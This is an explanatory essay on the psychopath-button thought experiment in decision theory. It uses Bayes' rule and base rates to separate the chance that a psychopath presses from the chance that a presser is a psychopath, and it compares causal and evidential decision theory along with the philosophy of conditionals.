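# Confusing P(button | psychopath) with P(psychopath | button): base rates and inferring one's own type from one's choice

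## The psychopath button and the two probabilities

The psychopath button is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Paul can kill every psychopath in the world by pressing a button. He cannot be certain that he isn't one himself, and he believes that pressing the button is the kind of thing a psychopath would do. Philosophers use the case to test rival rules of rational choice. Some readers object that it confuses the probability that a psychopath would press the button with the probability that someone who presses it is a psychopath.

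The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, and it can be very different from P(B | A). Nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but hardly any tall people play basketball for a living, because tall people vastly outnumber professional players. Psychopaths are rare too, so even if nearly all of them would press the button, they might make up only a small share of the people who would.

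### Egan's story

The philosopher Andy Egan described the case in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005), which the *Philosophical Review* published in 2007. He credited David Braddon-Mitchell with suggesting it. Paul is debating whether to press a "kill all psychopaths" button. He thinks it would be much better to live in a world with no psychopaths. But he is also "quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button", and he very strongly prefers living in a world with psychopaths to dying. Egan asks readers to set their theories aside, imagine themselves in Paul's place, and consider whether they would press the button and whether they would think themselves irrational for not pressing it.

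The puzzle needs two assumptions that Egan leaves implicit and Schwarz states in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, a commentary on the case. The first is that Paul already is or is not a psychopath, and pressing the button would not turn him into one. The second is that he starts out thinking he probably is not one. If he already believed he was a psychopath, he would expect pressing the button to kill him and would not press it, so there would be little to argue about.

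### Bayes' rule

Call psychopathy Paul's type, T: a fixed trait that a person may have without knowing it. The base rate is the share of a population that has the type. Paul's prior, π, is his own probability of having the type before he takes his choice into account, P(T). The base rate and the prior are equal if Paul regards himself as a random member of the population. They can come apart if he knows something about himself that distinguishes him from the average person. The remaining quantities link the type to the choice:

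- The press rates are the chances of pressing among people with the type, a = P(press | T), and among people without it, b = P(press | not T).
- The posterior is the probability of having the type given the choice: q = P(T | press) for someone who presses, and r = P(T | refrain) for someone who does not.
- The likelihood ratio, a/b, measures how much more often psychopaths press than other people do.

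The argument about Paul turns on the difference between a and q. To get from one to the other, start from the definition of conditional probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives in its standard form: P(A | B) is the probability that A and B are both true, divided by the probability of B, provided that B has some chance of being true. The probability that Paul is a psychopath and presses is πa. The probability that he is not a psychopath and presses is (1 − π)b. These are the only ways in which he can press, so the probability of pressing is their sum, and

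q = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

This is Bayes' rule, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. Replacing each press rate with the corresponding rate of refraining gives r:

r = π(1 − a) / (π(1 − a) + (1 − π)(1 − b)).

The rule is often easier to use with odds. The odds of having the type are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, so a prior of 1% amounts to odds of 1 to 99. In that form,

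q/(1 − q) = π/(1 − π) × a/b.

Pressing multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. A large ratio can still leave the odds low if they started low enough.

Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 are psychopaths, and that 90 of them would press the button. Suppose also that 495 of the other 9,900 people, or 5%, would press it.

| | Press | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | 90 | 10 | 100 |
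| Others | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The top row gives the press rate among psychopaths, a = 90/100, or 90%. The "Press" column gives the posterior, q = 90/585, or about 15%. Among people who refrain, 10 in 9,415 are psychopaths, so r is about 0.1%. The odds form gives the same answer for q. The likelihood ratio is 90%/5% = 18, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, and 2/13 is about 15%. Learning that someone pressed makes it about fifteen times likelier that they are a psychopath, but most people who press are not psychopaths.

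The value of a alone therefore barely constrains q. If the same 90 psychopaths press but only 10 of the 9,900 others do, 90 of the 100 pressers are psychopaths, and q is 90%. It rises from 15% only because fewer of the others press.

The same arithmetic limits what Paul can consistently believe. Write p for his act credence, his own probability while deliberating that he will press. His prior must then be the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how likely he thinks each act is:

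π = pq + (1 − p)r.

If π is 1% and q is 90%, p can be no higher than about 1.1%. So a man who is nearly sure he is not a psychopath, and nearly sure he is one if he presses the button, must be nearly sure he will not press it.

### Two ways of valuing the act

Egan puts no numbers on Paul's preferences. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, supplies some for a variant that the philosopher Richard Holton suggested, in which a woman called Lil can deactivate all androids and might be one herself. (Bales prefers this version because it avoids talk of exterminating people with a mental health condition.) Death counts as −100 and a world rid of androids as +5. For Paul, the same numbers give this table:

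| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −95 | +5 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

The −95 combines the loss of Paul's life with the gain he sees in the other deaths. The expected value of pressing is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the dispute is over which probability to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by how good the world probably is given that one does it, while causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Egan states the difference using the philosopher David Lewis's notion of a dependency hypothesis, K, which is a complete account of how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what he does. In both theories, an act's value is a weighted average of its values under the various hypotheses.

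- Under EDT, the weight on each K is its probability given the act, P(K | act).
- Under CDT, the weight on each K is its unconditional probability, P(K).

Only two hypotheses matter to Paul. Either pressing would kill him along with the other psychopaths, or it would leave him alive in a world without them. The fatal hypothesis is true exactly when he is a psychopath. EDT therefore gives it the weight q when he considers pressing, while CDT gives it the weight π, because pressing does nothing to make him a psychopath:

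- EDT value of pressing = −95q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 100q
- CDT value of pressing = −95π + 5(1 − π) = 5 − 100π

Refraining is worth 0 to Paul whatever his type, so r has no effect on the comparison. In the population of 10,000, π is 1% and pressing is worth +4 by CDT, the figure Bales obtains for Lil, so a causal decision theorist who sticks to the 1% prior presses. By EDT, with q at about 15%, pressing is worth about −10, so an evidential decision theorist refrains.

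### The break-even probability

Pressing and refraining are equally good when the probability of being a psychopath makes the value of pressing exactly 0. Call that probability τ. Setting 5 − 100τ = 0 gives τ = 5%. In general, if Paul stands to gain a certain amount by pressing when he is not a psychopath, and to lose a certain amount when he is,

τ = gain / (gain + loss),

which here is 5/(5 + 95). Schwarz uses payoffs of +10 and −90 for the same story, which puts the break-even point at 10%.

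If refraining is worth 0, a causal decision theorist presses when the prior π is below the threshold τ, and an evidential decision theorist presses when the posterior q is below τ. They disagree about Paul only when τ lies between π and q. The next table varies the prior and keeps the press rates at 90% and 5%.

| Prior (π) | Posterior (q) | CDT value of pressing | EDT value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
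| 0.1% | 1.8% | +4.9 | +3.2 |
| 1% | 15.4% | +4 | −10.4 |
| 5% | 48.6% | 0 | −43.6 |
| 10% | 66.7% | −5 | −61.7 |

If psychopaths are rare enough, pressing is better under both theories. Refraining becomes better under EDT once the prior passes about 0.3%, and under CDT once it passes 5%, so the theories conflict only between those values. This range depends on the stakes. Suppose Paul minded dying ten times as much, so that pressing as a psychopath left him worse off by 995 instead of 95. The break-even probability would fall to 0.5%, and at a prior of 1% refraining would be better under CDT too. For the theories to conflict, "very strongly prefers" has to mean strongly enough for q to deter Paul, but not so strongly that the prior alone would deter him.

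### Why many philosophers had preferred the causal theory

Egan introduces the button, a case against CDT, after the smoking lesion, a case against EDT. Susan knows that smoking and lung cancer are correlated, but in her world smoking does not cause cancer. A hidden condition tends to cause both. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer. Under EDT she should abstain, because smoking is evidence that she has the condition and so that she will get cancer. Under CDT she should smoke, because abstaining would not prevent cancer. Egan, like many others, thinks it clear that Susan should smoke, and that refusing would be what Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same contrast between efficacious acts, which tend to produce good outcomes, and auspicious acts, which are merely signs of them.

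### Egan's case against the causal theory

Egan was a convert to CDT, and his argument against it has the same form as the one that turned him against EDT. A correct theory of rational decision would never favour an irrational act, pressing the button is irrational, and CDT favours pressing it, so CDT is not the correct theory. Egan does not return to EDT, which he still thinks fails in Susan's case, and he admits that he has no third theory to offer.

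Egan supports the claim that pressing is irrational with an intuition about the case and a principle that would explain it. He reports that nearly everyone has the intuition that Paul should not press, whereas some readers lack the corresponding intuition about a companion story involving a would-be murderer. The principle is that, given two options, it is irrational to choose the one that you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome. Paul can see in advance that if he presses, he will very probably kill himself. Egan adds in a footnote that an act that will probably turn out badly can still be worth doing if the unlikely good result is good enough. Under this principle, pressing is irrational when q is above τ and high enough for Paul to be confident that the button would kill him, however low π is.

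Susan and Paul both use unconditional probabilities, which ignore what their choices would reveal. This keeps Susan from giving up a pleasure for no benefit, but it leads Paul into a danger that his own choice would bring about. The results differ because Susan's condition causes cancer whether or not she smokes, while psychopathy harms Paul only if he presses. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a forum post about Egan's paper, shows how a small change makes Susan's case like Paul's. In its version, a rare gene makes people likely to smoke and makes them vulnerable to cancer if they do. Susan's smoking is then evidence that she has the gene and that smoking is dangerous for her. If she judges the danger only by how rare the gene is, she will smoke. According to the post, CDT would favour abstaining if the gene were common, just as it favours not pressing for Paul once π is above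 τ.

Egan illustrates the same fault with a story about time travel. You want to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria, and you could either smuggle it out beforehand or try to prevent the fire. You have skilled helpers, good equipment and plenty of time, so it seems likely that you would succeed if you tried to prevent the fire. But you know that the fire happened, and you are convinced that nobody can change the past. Trying to prevent it will therefore fail, and smuggling is the better plan. On Egan's reading, CDT ranks the two plans without using that knowledge. He does not think the example depends on certainty, because trying to change the past becomes a worse idea as your information about it becomes more reliable. Similarly, the case against Paul pressing the button strengthens steadily as q rises.

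Ahmed (2012), in *Push the Button*, rejects Egan's verdict and defends pressing with an argument about consistency. Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, retells the argument with two buttons, each of which kills all psychopaths. Pressing the blue button costs a small fee and is no evidence of psychopathy. Pressing the death's-head button is free but is strong evidence of it. With a fee of one unit and a 1% prior that Paul is a psychopath, pressing blue is worth +3 if his only alternative is to refrain, and everyone agrees that he should press it. If he must press one of the two buttons, psychopaths die either way, and death's-head saves him the fee whatever his type, so a causal decision theorist presses death's-head. But if death's-head is better than blue, and blue is better than refraining, then death's-head should be better than refraining, and those were Paul's two options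 in Egan's case.

An evidential decision theorist can resist the argument at the second step by paying the fee. With the posterior at 15%, EDT ranks blue at +3, refraining at 0 and death's-head at about −10, which is a consistent order. The argument is a problem for anyone who agrees with CDT about the choice between the two buttons and with Egan about the original one. Ahmed concludes that we must abandon the intuition about Paul and that CDT stands. Noonan accepts the link between the choices but argues that, because pressing is plainly worse than refraining in Egan's case, the causal reasoning that leads to pressing must already be wrong in the simpler cases where many philosophers accept it. Schwarz rejects the link because Paul's credence that he is a psychopath should depend on what he expects to do, which depends on the buttons available. The 1% therefore need not carry over from one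 choice to the next. On this view, we also can't assume that CDT favours pressing in Egan's case.

The strength of Egan's own argument depends on q. In the population of 10,000, a person who presses has about an 85% chance of surviving in the world he wanted. Pressing still has the lower expected value under EDT, because a 15% risk of death is too high for a gain of 5, but he couldn't be confident that pressing would cause the worse outcome. Egan's principle requires that confidence, so q must be well above one half. With the prior at 1% and 90% of psychopaths pressing, q passes one half only if fewer than 90 of the 9,900 others press (less than 1%). Egan gives no press rates or value for q, just Paul's confidence that only a psychopath would press such a button.

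## The objection that the puzzle reverses a conditional probability

Some readers think Paul's confidence is unjustified because he knows a, the press rate among psychopaths, but reasons as though he knew q, the probability that someone who presses is a psychopath. This is inverse confusion, the mistake of treating P(A | B) as if it were P(B | A).

The objection appears in an answer to *how would logical decision theories address the psychopath*, a question on the online forum LessWrong. The questioner had read that CDT agents press the button and EDT agents don't, and asked about newer theories. One of these is functional decision theory (FDT), which evaluates an act by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure produced it. The answer describes an FDT agent called Frank, who doesn't press because he would rather live among psychopaths than die. The respondent doesn't dispute Frank's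 reasoning, but calls Paul's belief that only a psychopath would press the "main controversial piece" and thinks it "mixes up" P(button | psychopath) and P(psychopath | button). The respondent still accepts the belief as part of the puzzle, and adds that no decision theory can be expected to rescue people from false beliefs about the world.

A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that if psychopathy causes people to press the button but pressing does not cause psychopathy, then Paul "should not be confident that only psychopaths would push the button". The commenter also blames the description of the problem. CDT takes a causal diagram and returns a decision, so a bad decision that results from a bad diagram does not count against the theory.

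### Why the mistake is easy to make

Most people know psychopaths by description, as people who feel little remorse and will harm others for small gains. They can easily imagine such a person pressing the button, and so can estimate a. But the description doesn't tell them how many other people would press or how many psychopaths there are, so b and π remain open. To learn q directly, Paul would need evidence such as a record of everyone who had ever pressed a button like this one and how many of them were psychopaths.

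The mistake is easier to make because people often say "only a psychopath would do that" to condemn an act, without meaning to count the people who do it. One participant in the LessWrong thread takes the phrase to imply that psychopathy affects the choice through a person's values about killing. On that reading, Paul's belief explains why psychopaths press the button, but whether anyone else would press it depends on how strongly their values deter them.

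The same participant finds it odd that the story seems to imply that both psychopaths and non-psychopaths would consider pressing the button, and would decide against it only after working through the logic. But a non-psychopath whose values always ruled out pressing would not need the logic.

### How strong the objection can be made

Paul's own case is a reason to doubt that b is tiny. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, believes the world would be much better without psychopaths, and is seriously considering pressing the button. If ordinary people can share his preferences and temptation, some of them may well press it.

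Under CDT, Paul should press only if the prior π is below the break-even probability of 5%. But the lower the prior, the larger the likelihood ratio he needs before he can be confident that a presser is a psychopath. At a prior of 1%, psychopaths must be 99 times as likely to press as other people for q to reach 50%, and 891 times as likely for it to reach 90%. At a prior of 0.1%, the ratios are 999 and 8,991. Egan's case therefore requires psychopaths to be rare enough that Paul should press under CDT, and everyone else to be so reluctant to press that most pressers are still psychopaths.

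Even Paul's being "quite confident" that ordinary people hardly ever press would not be enough. Suppose he is 90% sure that b is 0.1%, which would make q about 90% (with π at 1% and a at 90%). He allows a 10% chance that he has misjudged people and that b is really 20%. Averaging over the two possibilities gives an overall b of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%,

and at that rate q is only about 30%. The small chance that he is wrong about other people matters so much because, if he is wrong, there are far more ordinary pressers. Learning that someone had pressed would raise the probability of the 20% hypothesis from 10% to about 70%. So if Paul pressed, he would have more reason to doubt his generalisation about pressers than to conclude that he was a psychopath.

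The LessWrong respondent describes a related puzzle in which evidence works this way. A button kills everyone who would press it given the chance. You might want to be rid of such people because you expect them to be bad neighbours. But if you come to believe that your own decision theory recommends pressing, you should become less confident that they are.

This matters for Egan's argument because he relies on readers' intuition that Paul would be irrational to press. If readers form that intuition by assuming that q is about as high as a, they are judging a much more dangerous button than Paul's evidence suggests. Their intuition might be right about that button but tell us little about Paul's.

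### Whether one-way causation is enough to undermine Paul's confidence

According to the commenter who appeals to causation, Paul can understand his belief in two ways. If he reads it as "if I push the button, I will be a psychopath" and draws an arrow in his causal diagram from pressing to psychopathy, then under CDT he should not press. If he draws the arrow only from psychopathy to pressing, he should give up his confidence. Egan's case, taken literally, excludes the first arrow, so if the commenter is right about the second, the case fails.

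But the claim about one-way causation is false as a general rule. Measles causes both fever and Koplik's spots, which are small white spots on the inside of the cheeks, and neither symptom causes measles. A fever is weak evidence of measles because many other illnesses cause fevers, whereas Koplik's spots are strong evidence because hardly anything else causes them. The two symptoms differ in b, the rate at which people without the disease have the symptom.

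The arithmetic shows why the direction of an arrow puts no limit on q. In the population of 10,000 with 100 psychopaths, 90 people are psychopaths who press, or 0.9% of the total. There are two ways to calculate that share:

πa = 1% × 90% = 0.9%

pq = 5.85% × 15.4% = 0.9%

Here p is the share of the whole population who press. The first calculation splits people by type and then counts who presses, as someone who thinks of psychopathy as the cause might do. The second splits them by whether they press and then counts the psychopaths. Both describe the same people, and any table of two yes-or-no facts can be split either way. If psychopathy causes pressing, q can be 15%, 90% or 99%, depending on how many non-psychopaths press.

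One other participant in the discussion argues, on the same point, that observation alone could never distinguish a world in which cigarettes cause cancer from one in which a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Another replies to the commenter that statistics on many variables can show which variables cause which, citing Yudkowsky's *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* (2012). Even if that is right, Paul has only two variables, and he needs q, which he could read off the statistics without knowing which caused which.

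The commenter also reasons from effect to cause when discussing Egan's companion story. Mary wants to shoot Alfred, but a brain lesion that leads people to shoot also makes them miss. The commenter stresses that Mary's choice can't give her the lesion or remove it, but suggests that if she suspects she has it, this is probably because she wouldn't be contemplating murder without it. This inference has the same form as Paul's, and it is reasonable if few people without the lesion contemplate murder.

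A narrower version of the comment still holds. If all Paul knows is that psychopathy causes people to press, he can't conclude that only psychopaths press, because other things might cause it too. He needs a reason other than the direction of causation to think that b is very small.

### The inference in Bales's android case

A published version of the case shows how easy the step is to miss. Bales calls the story of Lil and the androids the Blade Runner's Button, and uses it in a defence of CDT that depends on what happens after an agent forms an intention. In the story, set in a future where androids often commit murder, Lil thinks she is unlikely to be an android. She knows that "humans tend not to press such buttons", and that androids would be likely to press because their programming gives them subconscious self-destructive tendencies. Bales writes that Lil therefore thinks "only an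 android would be likely to press the button", and that if she does press it, "she's almost certainly an android".

Unlike Paul, Lil knows something about b as well as a. Her first conclusion follows if "likely" means more likely than not, because any given android would probably press and any given human probably would not. Her second conclusion is about q, so it requires the prior and a much more precise estimate of b than "tend not to" provides. The next table keeps the prior at 1% and the press rate among androids at 90%, and varies the press rate among humans. The last column uses Bales's payoffs.

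| Press rate among humans (b) | Chance that a presser is an android (q) | EDT value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2% | +2.8 |
| 20% | 4.3% | +0.7 |
| 10% | 8.3% | −3.3 |
| 5% | 15.4% | −10.4 |
| 1% | 47.6% | −42.6 |
| 0.1% | 90.1% | −85.1 |
| 0.01% | 98.9% | −93.9 |

In every row, humans tend not to press the button and androids are likely to press it. Lil's evidence fits them all, but she could call herself "almost certainly" an android only in the last row or two.

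Bales illustrates the change in Lil's beliefs with a credence of 0.01 that she is an android before she forms the intention to press, and 0.99 afterwards. He gives these figures for concreteness and does not derive one from the other. In odds, she goes from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, so the likelihood ratio has to be

99 × 99 = 9,801.

If 90% of androids would intend to press, at most about 1 human in 10,900 could. In a city of a million people, 1% of them androids, 9,000 androids would intend to press and only about 91 of the 990,000 humans would. Even if every android intended to press, the limit for humans would be 1 in 9,801. An author can stipulate numbers like these, but nobody would guess them from being told that humans tend not to press.

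Bales doesn't need such an extreme figure to show that Lil should change her mind. With his payoffs, keeping the intention to press is worth 5 − 100q once she has updated her credence to q, so under CDT she should abandon it whenever q is above 5%. Even if her estimate of q were too high by more than 80 percentage points, she would still be right to refrain.

### When correcting the mistake changes the advice

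If Paul confuses the two probabilities, he takes q to be 90% because a is 90%, and the value of pressing under EDT is −85. If b is 5%, the correct posterior is 15% and the value is about −10. He greatly overestimates the danger, but under EDT he should not press in either case.

For the correction to reverse EDT's advice, enough other people have to press to bring q below 5%. In the population of 10,000, the 90 psychopaths who press lose 95 each, which makes 8,550. Each of the other pressers gains 5, so it takes 1,710 of them to balance that loss. There are 9,900 people who are not psychopaths, and 1,710 is 17.3% of them. EDT therefore advises pressing only if more than about 17% of ordinary people would press. The general condition is

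b > a × π/(1 − π) × loss/gain.

The threshold is proportional to a, so if only half of psychopaths would press, it falls to 9.6%. It also depends on the prior and the stakes. The next table keeps a at 90%.

| Prior (π) | Gain | Loss | EDT advises pressing if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 95 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 95 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 10 | 90 | 8.2% |
| 1% | 5 | 995 | never |

In the third row, which uses Schwarz's payoffs, half as many ordinary pressers are enough. In the last row, where Paul minds dying ten times as much, no press rate is high enough. Even if every ordinary person pressed, a presser's chance of being a psychopath would be 0.9%, above the break-even probability of 0.5%. The correction matters most when psychopaths are very rare and the stakes are moderate. At a prior of 0.1%, EDT recommends pressing to a man who thinks that 1 ordinary person in 50 would press, but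 he would not press if he confused the two conditional probabilities.

A participant in the LessWrong thread starts with a prior of about 0.2% that Paul is a psychopath, takes "quite confident" to mean 90%, and concludes that pressing would raise the probability to around 2%. Bayes' rule gives that result if psychopaths are ten times as likely to press as other people. With a loss of 100 and a gain of 1, the expected value of pressing is then about −1. The participant regards the inputs as rough guesses, and so concludes that Paul doesn't have enough information and that it doesn't really matter which decision theory he uses. It's fair to say that rough guesses are a problem here. If 90% of psychopaths press, a likelihood ratio of ten means that 9% of ordinary people do, and EDT would reverse its advice if that figure were 18%. But the choice of theory does matter if we take the participant's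 figures as they stand. With the prior fixed at 0.2%, the expected value of pressing under CDT is about +0.8, so CDT advises pressing while EDT advises against it.

By EDT's reckoning, Paul also loses little through inverse confusion. With the same 1% prior and loss of 95, if 40% of ordinary people would press, his confusion makes him pass up an act worth +2.8. The most he could lose this way is about 4, the value of pressing if every ordinary person would press. He could lose far more by ignoring the evidence his choice gives about his type. If only 0.1% of ordinary people would press and Paul keeps using the 1% prior, he values pressing at +4, when by EDT's figures it is worth −85.

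The correction is a bigger problem for Egan's explanation of why pressing is irrational, which works only if q is well above one half, and so only if b is below about 1%. If between 1% and 17% of ordinary people would press, Paul should still refrain according to EDT, but he should expect to survive if he presses, and pressing does not count as irrational under Egan's principle.

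## The reply that the puzzle states the right probability

This reply holds that Paul hasn't reversed anything, because his belief was about q from the start. The objection assumes that he starts from a, the press rate among psychopaths, and reaches q by mistake. But Egan writes that *only* a psychopath would press such a button, which is a claim about the people who press. If only members vote, then everyone who votes is a member, even if many members don't vote. Likewise, "only a psychopath would press" rules out pressers who aren't psychopaths, and it could be true even if most psychopaths wouldn't press.

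The LessWrong respondent who raised the objection ends up close to this position, accepting Paul's belief because readers have no other information about how pressing the button relates to psychopathy.

Thought experiments often rely on stipulated facts. In Egan's case about Susan, smoking doesn't cause cancer, and nobody treats that as a medical error. Paul's confidence can be stipulated in the same way. Decision theory is about what a person should do given his beliefs and desires, so a badly founded belief is a different kind of fault from an irrational choice. Someone who wrongly thinks a bridge is about to collapse would still be foolish to cross it to save a minute's walk.

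Egan's story of Mary and Alfred supports the reply. Egan describes what the lesion does to people who have it, but he also writes that "most shooters have this lesion", which is the fact Mary needs to judge her own chance of having the lesion if she shoots. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* shortens the story and leaves that sentence out. In this version, Mary knows that the lesion causes murderous tendencies and bad aim, and she is "quite confident" that she has it, conditional on shooting. A reader who saw only the short version could fairly raise the LessWrong objection.

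Paul's story could include a statistic of the same kind. Suppose researchers offered a convincing dummy button to 10,000 people, 100 of them pressed it, and 90 of those 100 turned out to be psychopaths. Paul could take q to be 90% directly from these results. He wouldn't have to reverse a conditional probability, so he wouldn't need to know how common psychopaths are or how many of them didn't press the button.

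Paul's own temptation also need not mean that b is large. Perhaps nearly everyone would like a world without psychopaths and is tempted to press the button, but only psychopaths press it. In that case, pressing would be strong evidence that Paul is a psychopath, even though being tempted would be almost no evidence.

Egan can stipulate what Paul believes, but he can't make readers believe it when they imagine themselves in Paul's place. A reader who is sure that many decent people would press may keep assuming so, and report an intuition about a case in which pressing is less likely to kill Paul. The stipulated beliefs also have to be consistent with one another, which limits how likely Paul can think it is that he will press.

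### If no ordinary person would press

Some retellings make Paul absolutely certain that only a psychopath would press. In that case b is 0, and Bayes' rule becomes

q = πa / (πa + (1 − π) × 0) = πa / πa = 1.

Both π and a cancel out. Everyone who presses is a psychopath, whether psychopaths are 1 person in 100 or 1 in a million, and whether nearly all of them would press or hardly any. This requires only that π and a are above zero, because otherwise nobody presses and q is undefined.

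The base-rate objection therefore fails against the version with certainty, where EDT and CDT also disagree most sharply. Under EDT, pressing is worth −95 to Paul at any prior probability above zero that he is a psychopath. Under CDT, it is worth +4 if that prior is 1% and almost +5 if it is one in a million.

If Paul isn't a psychopath and the rule has no exceptions, he won't press, however long he thinks about it.

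The base rate matters again if any non-psychopaths press the button. The next table shows q for several priors and several press rates among non-psychopaths, with a fixed at 90%.

| Prior (π) | b = 0 | b = 0.01% | b = 0.1% | b = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 98.9% | 90.1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 90.0% | 47.4% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 47.4% | 8.3% | 0.9% |

In every column but the first, q falls from top to bottom as psychopaths become rarer. In the bottom row, if 1 ordinary person in 100 would press, fewer than 1 presser in 100 is a psychopath.

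So "no ordinary person would press" and "almost no ordinary person would press" support very different conclusions about someone who does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) points out this difference between "all" and "almost all". All kiwis are birds and almost all birds fly, but no kiwi flies. In some patterns of argument, the conclusion is certain if the premises are certain, but it can be improbable if the premises are only highly probable. The step from "if he is not a psychopath, he will not press" to "if he presses, he is a psychopath" is an argument of this kind. When the premise has a probability of 99%, the conclusion could have a probability of 48%, 8% or 1%, as the last column of the table shows.

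This suggests a different source of error from the one the LessWrong respondent names. Without considering what psychopaths do, Paul might think that an ordinary person would almost certainly refrain, and conclude that a presser is almost certainly a psychopath. He would then be confusing q with 1 − b, the rate at which ordinary people refrain, rather than with a.

### What Paul is quite confident of

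Egan describes Paul as "quite confident", not certain, so it matters what he is confident about. The following table gives four possibilities, all assuming that π is 1% and a is 90%.

| What Paul is confident of | His confidence | Chance that a presser is a psychopath (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who presses is a psychopath | 90% | 90% |
| A given ordinary person would not press | 95% | 15% |
| No ordinary person at all would press | 90% | 15% |
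| Either he won't press or he is a psychopath | 95% | 15% |

The last three rows give the same q as the population of 10,000, in which 5% of ordinary people press. The third row assumes that half of ordinary people would press if Paul is wrong. A man could sincerely call himself quite confident in any of the four cases. With the usual payoffs, EDT's expected value for pressing is −85 in the first case and about −10 in the others.

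Egan's text supports the first row. He introduces Paul's belief with the word "unfortunately", and the belief is bad news for Paul only if he could infer something about himself from pressing. Egan's explanation of why pressing is irrational also works only if q is well above one half. In Mary's case, Egan uses her credences on the supposition that she shoots, and he writes that the analysis of Paul's case is "relevantly similar". Schwarz reads Paul's case the same way, treating a decision to press as strong evidence of psychopathy.

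### Conditionals and conditional probability

A theory about the word "if" also supports this reading. "If Paul presses, he is a psychopath" is an indicative conditional, the kind of "if" sentence people use when they don't know whether the first part is true. In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that people judge such a sentence by hypothetically adding the first part to their beliefs and asking how likely the second part then is. Ernest Adams later built a logic on this idea, in which the probability of "if A, B" is P(B | A).

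In the population of 10,000, "if Paul presses, he is a psychopath" therefore has a probability of 15%, while "if Paul is a psychopath, he will press" has a probability of 90%. Inverse confusion amounts to swapping the two halves of the sentence. If Adams is right, being 90% confident that "if Paul presses, he is a psychopath" is the same as having a q of 90%.

Philosophers disagree about this theory, largely because of a result that David Lewis proved in 1976. It seems natural to think of "if I press, I am a psychopath" as a statement that is either true or false, and of its probability as the probability that it is true. Call the statement C, and suppose that its probability always equals Paul's probability of being a psychopath given that he presses. This has to stay true when he learns new facts. If he learned that he was a psychopath, C would have a probability of 1. If he learned that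 he was not, it would have a probability of 0. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

P(C) = 1 × π + 0 × (1 − π) = π.

So the probability of C is 1%, the prior, but we assumed it was q, which is 15%. The same contradiction arises whenever pressing is evidence about the type, so no statement can play the role of C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry still links conditionals to conditional probability but no longer treats them as statements with truth conditions. On this view, being confident that B if A means being confident of B on the supposition that A, without believing any further statement. This changes nothing for Paul, because his confidence is still q.

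Robert Stalnaker tried to preserve truth conditions by counting "if A, B" as true when B is true in the possible world that differs least from the actual one among those where A is true. The encyclopedia entry tests this theory on a draw from 100 straws, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. How likely is it that, if the straw you draw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm? Only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm, so the natural answer is 10%. But if you draw a 10 cm straw, the least different world in which it is longer than 10 cm is presumably one in which it is 11 cm. Stalnaker's theory then makes the conditional true for 91 of the 100 straws. The example is a good reason to prefer the conditional probability, at least for sentences like Paul's, which are about which of several groups something belongs to.

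Paul's sentence contains "would", however, which often signals a claim about what an act causes. Fusco gives the example of someone who knows that anxious people are more likely to see a therapist. This person's credence that she would be anxious if she saw a therapist is no higher than her credence that she is already anxious, because the visit wouldn't cause the anxiety. If we read Paul's belief causally too, its probability is π. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, and pressing wouldn't change that, so he should be quite confident that the causal claim is false. But in Egan's case, Paul is confident that only a psychopath would press, so the causal reading can't be the intended one.

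Even the causal reading gives q once Paul supposes that he presses. Fusco's argument, which comes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, relies on the assumption that when someone does perform an act, "if he performed it, S would be the case" is true exactly when S is. Among the 585 pressers, the causal conditional is therefore true of the 90 psychopaths and false of everyone else. Its probability given that Paul presses is 90/585, which is q. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, instead extends to "would" sentences the view that a conditional expresses a judgement under a supposition. Mohajeri (2024), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, quotes her later observation that on almost any understanding of conditionals, the probability of "if A, C" given A equals P(C | A).

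These results help the reply to the LessWrong objection, but they don't help Egan find a theory between CDT and EDT. Edgington proposed weighting each outcome by the probability, given the act, that the act contributes to it. Mohajeri applies this rule to a smoker whose genes cause both the smoking and the cancer. Her chance of cancer is 60% given that she smokes and 20% given that she quits. A long life is worth 10 more than a short one, and smoking adds 1. Smoking contributes to the outcome "a short life with the pleasure of smoking" because it causes the pleasure, even though it doesn't shorten her life, so that outcome gets a weight of 60%. Smoking scores 5 and quitting scores 8, as under EDT, even though Edgington had wanted the theory to favour smoking.

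Fusco proves a similar result for the causal conditionals that Egan uses. A theory that evaluates Paul's options by what he would believe about the button after pressing it implies that he should refrain, but it also implies that Susan should not smoke. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept that q is 90% and still deny that Paul should use it.

### "Either I don't press or I'm a psychopath"

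Logic textbooks use a simpler "if", the material conditional, which is false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. On this account, "if I press, I'm a psychopath" means only "either I don't press or I'm a psychopath". In the population of 10,000, this sentence is false only for the 495 people who press without being psychopaths. It is true for the other 9,505, so its probability is 95%, although q is 15%.

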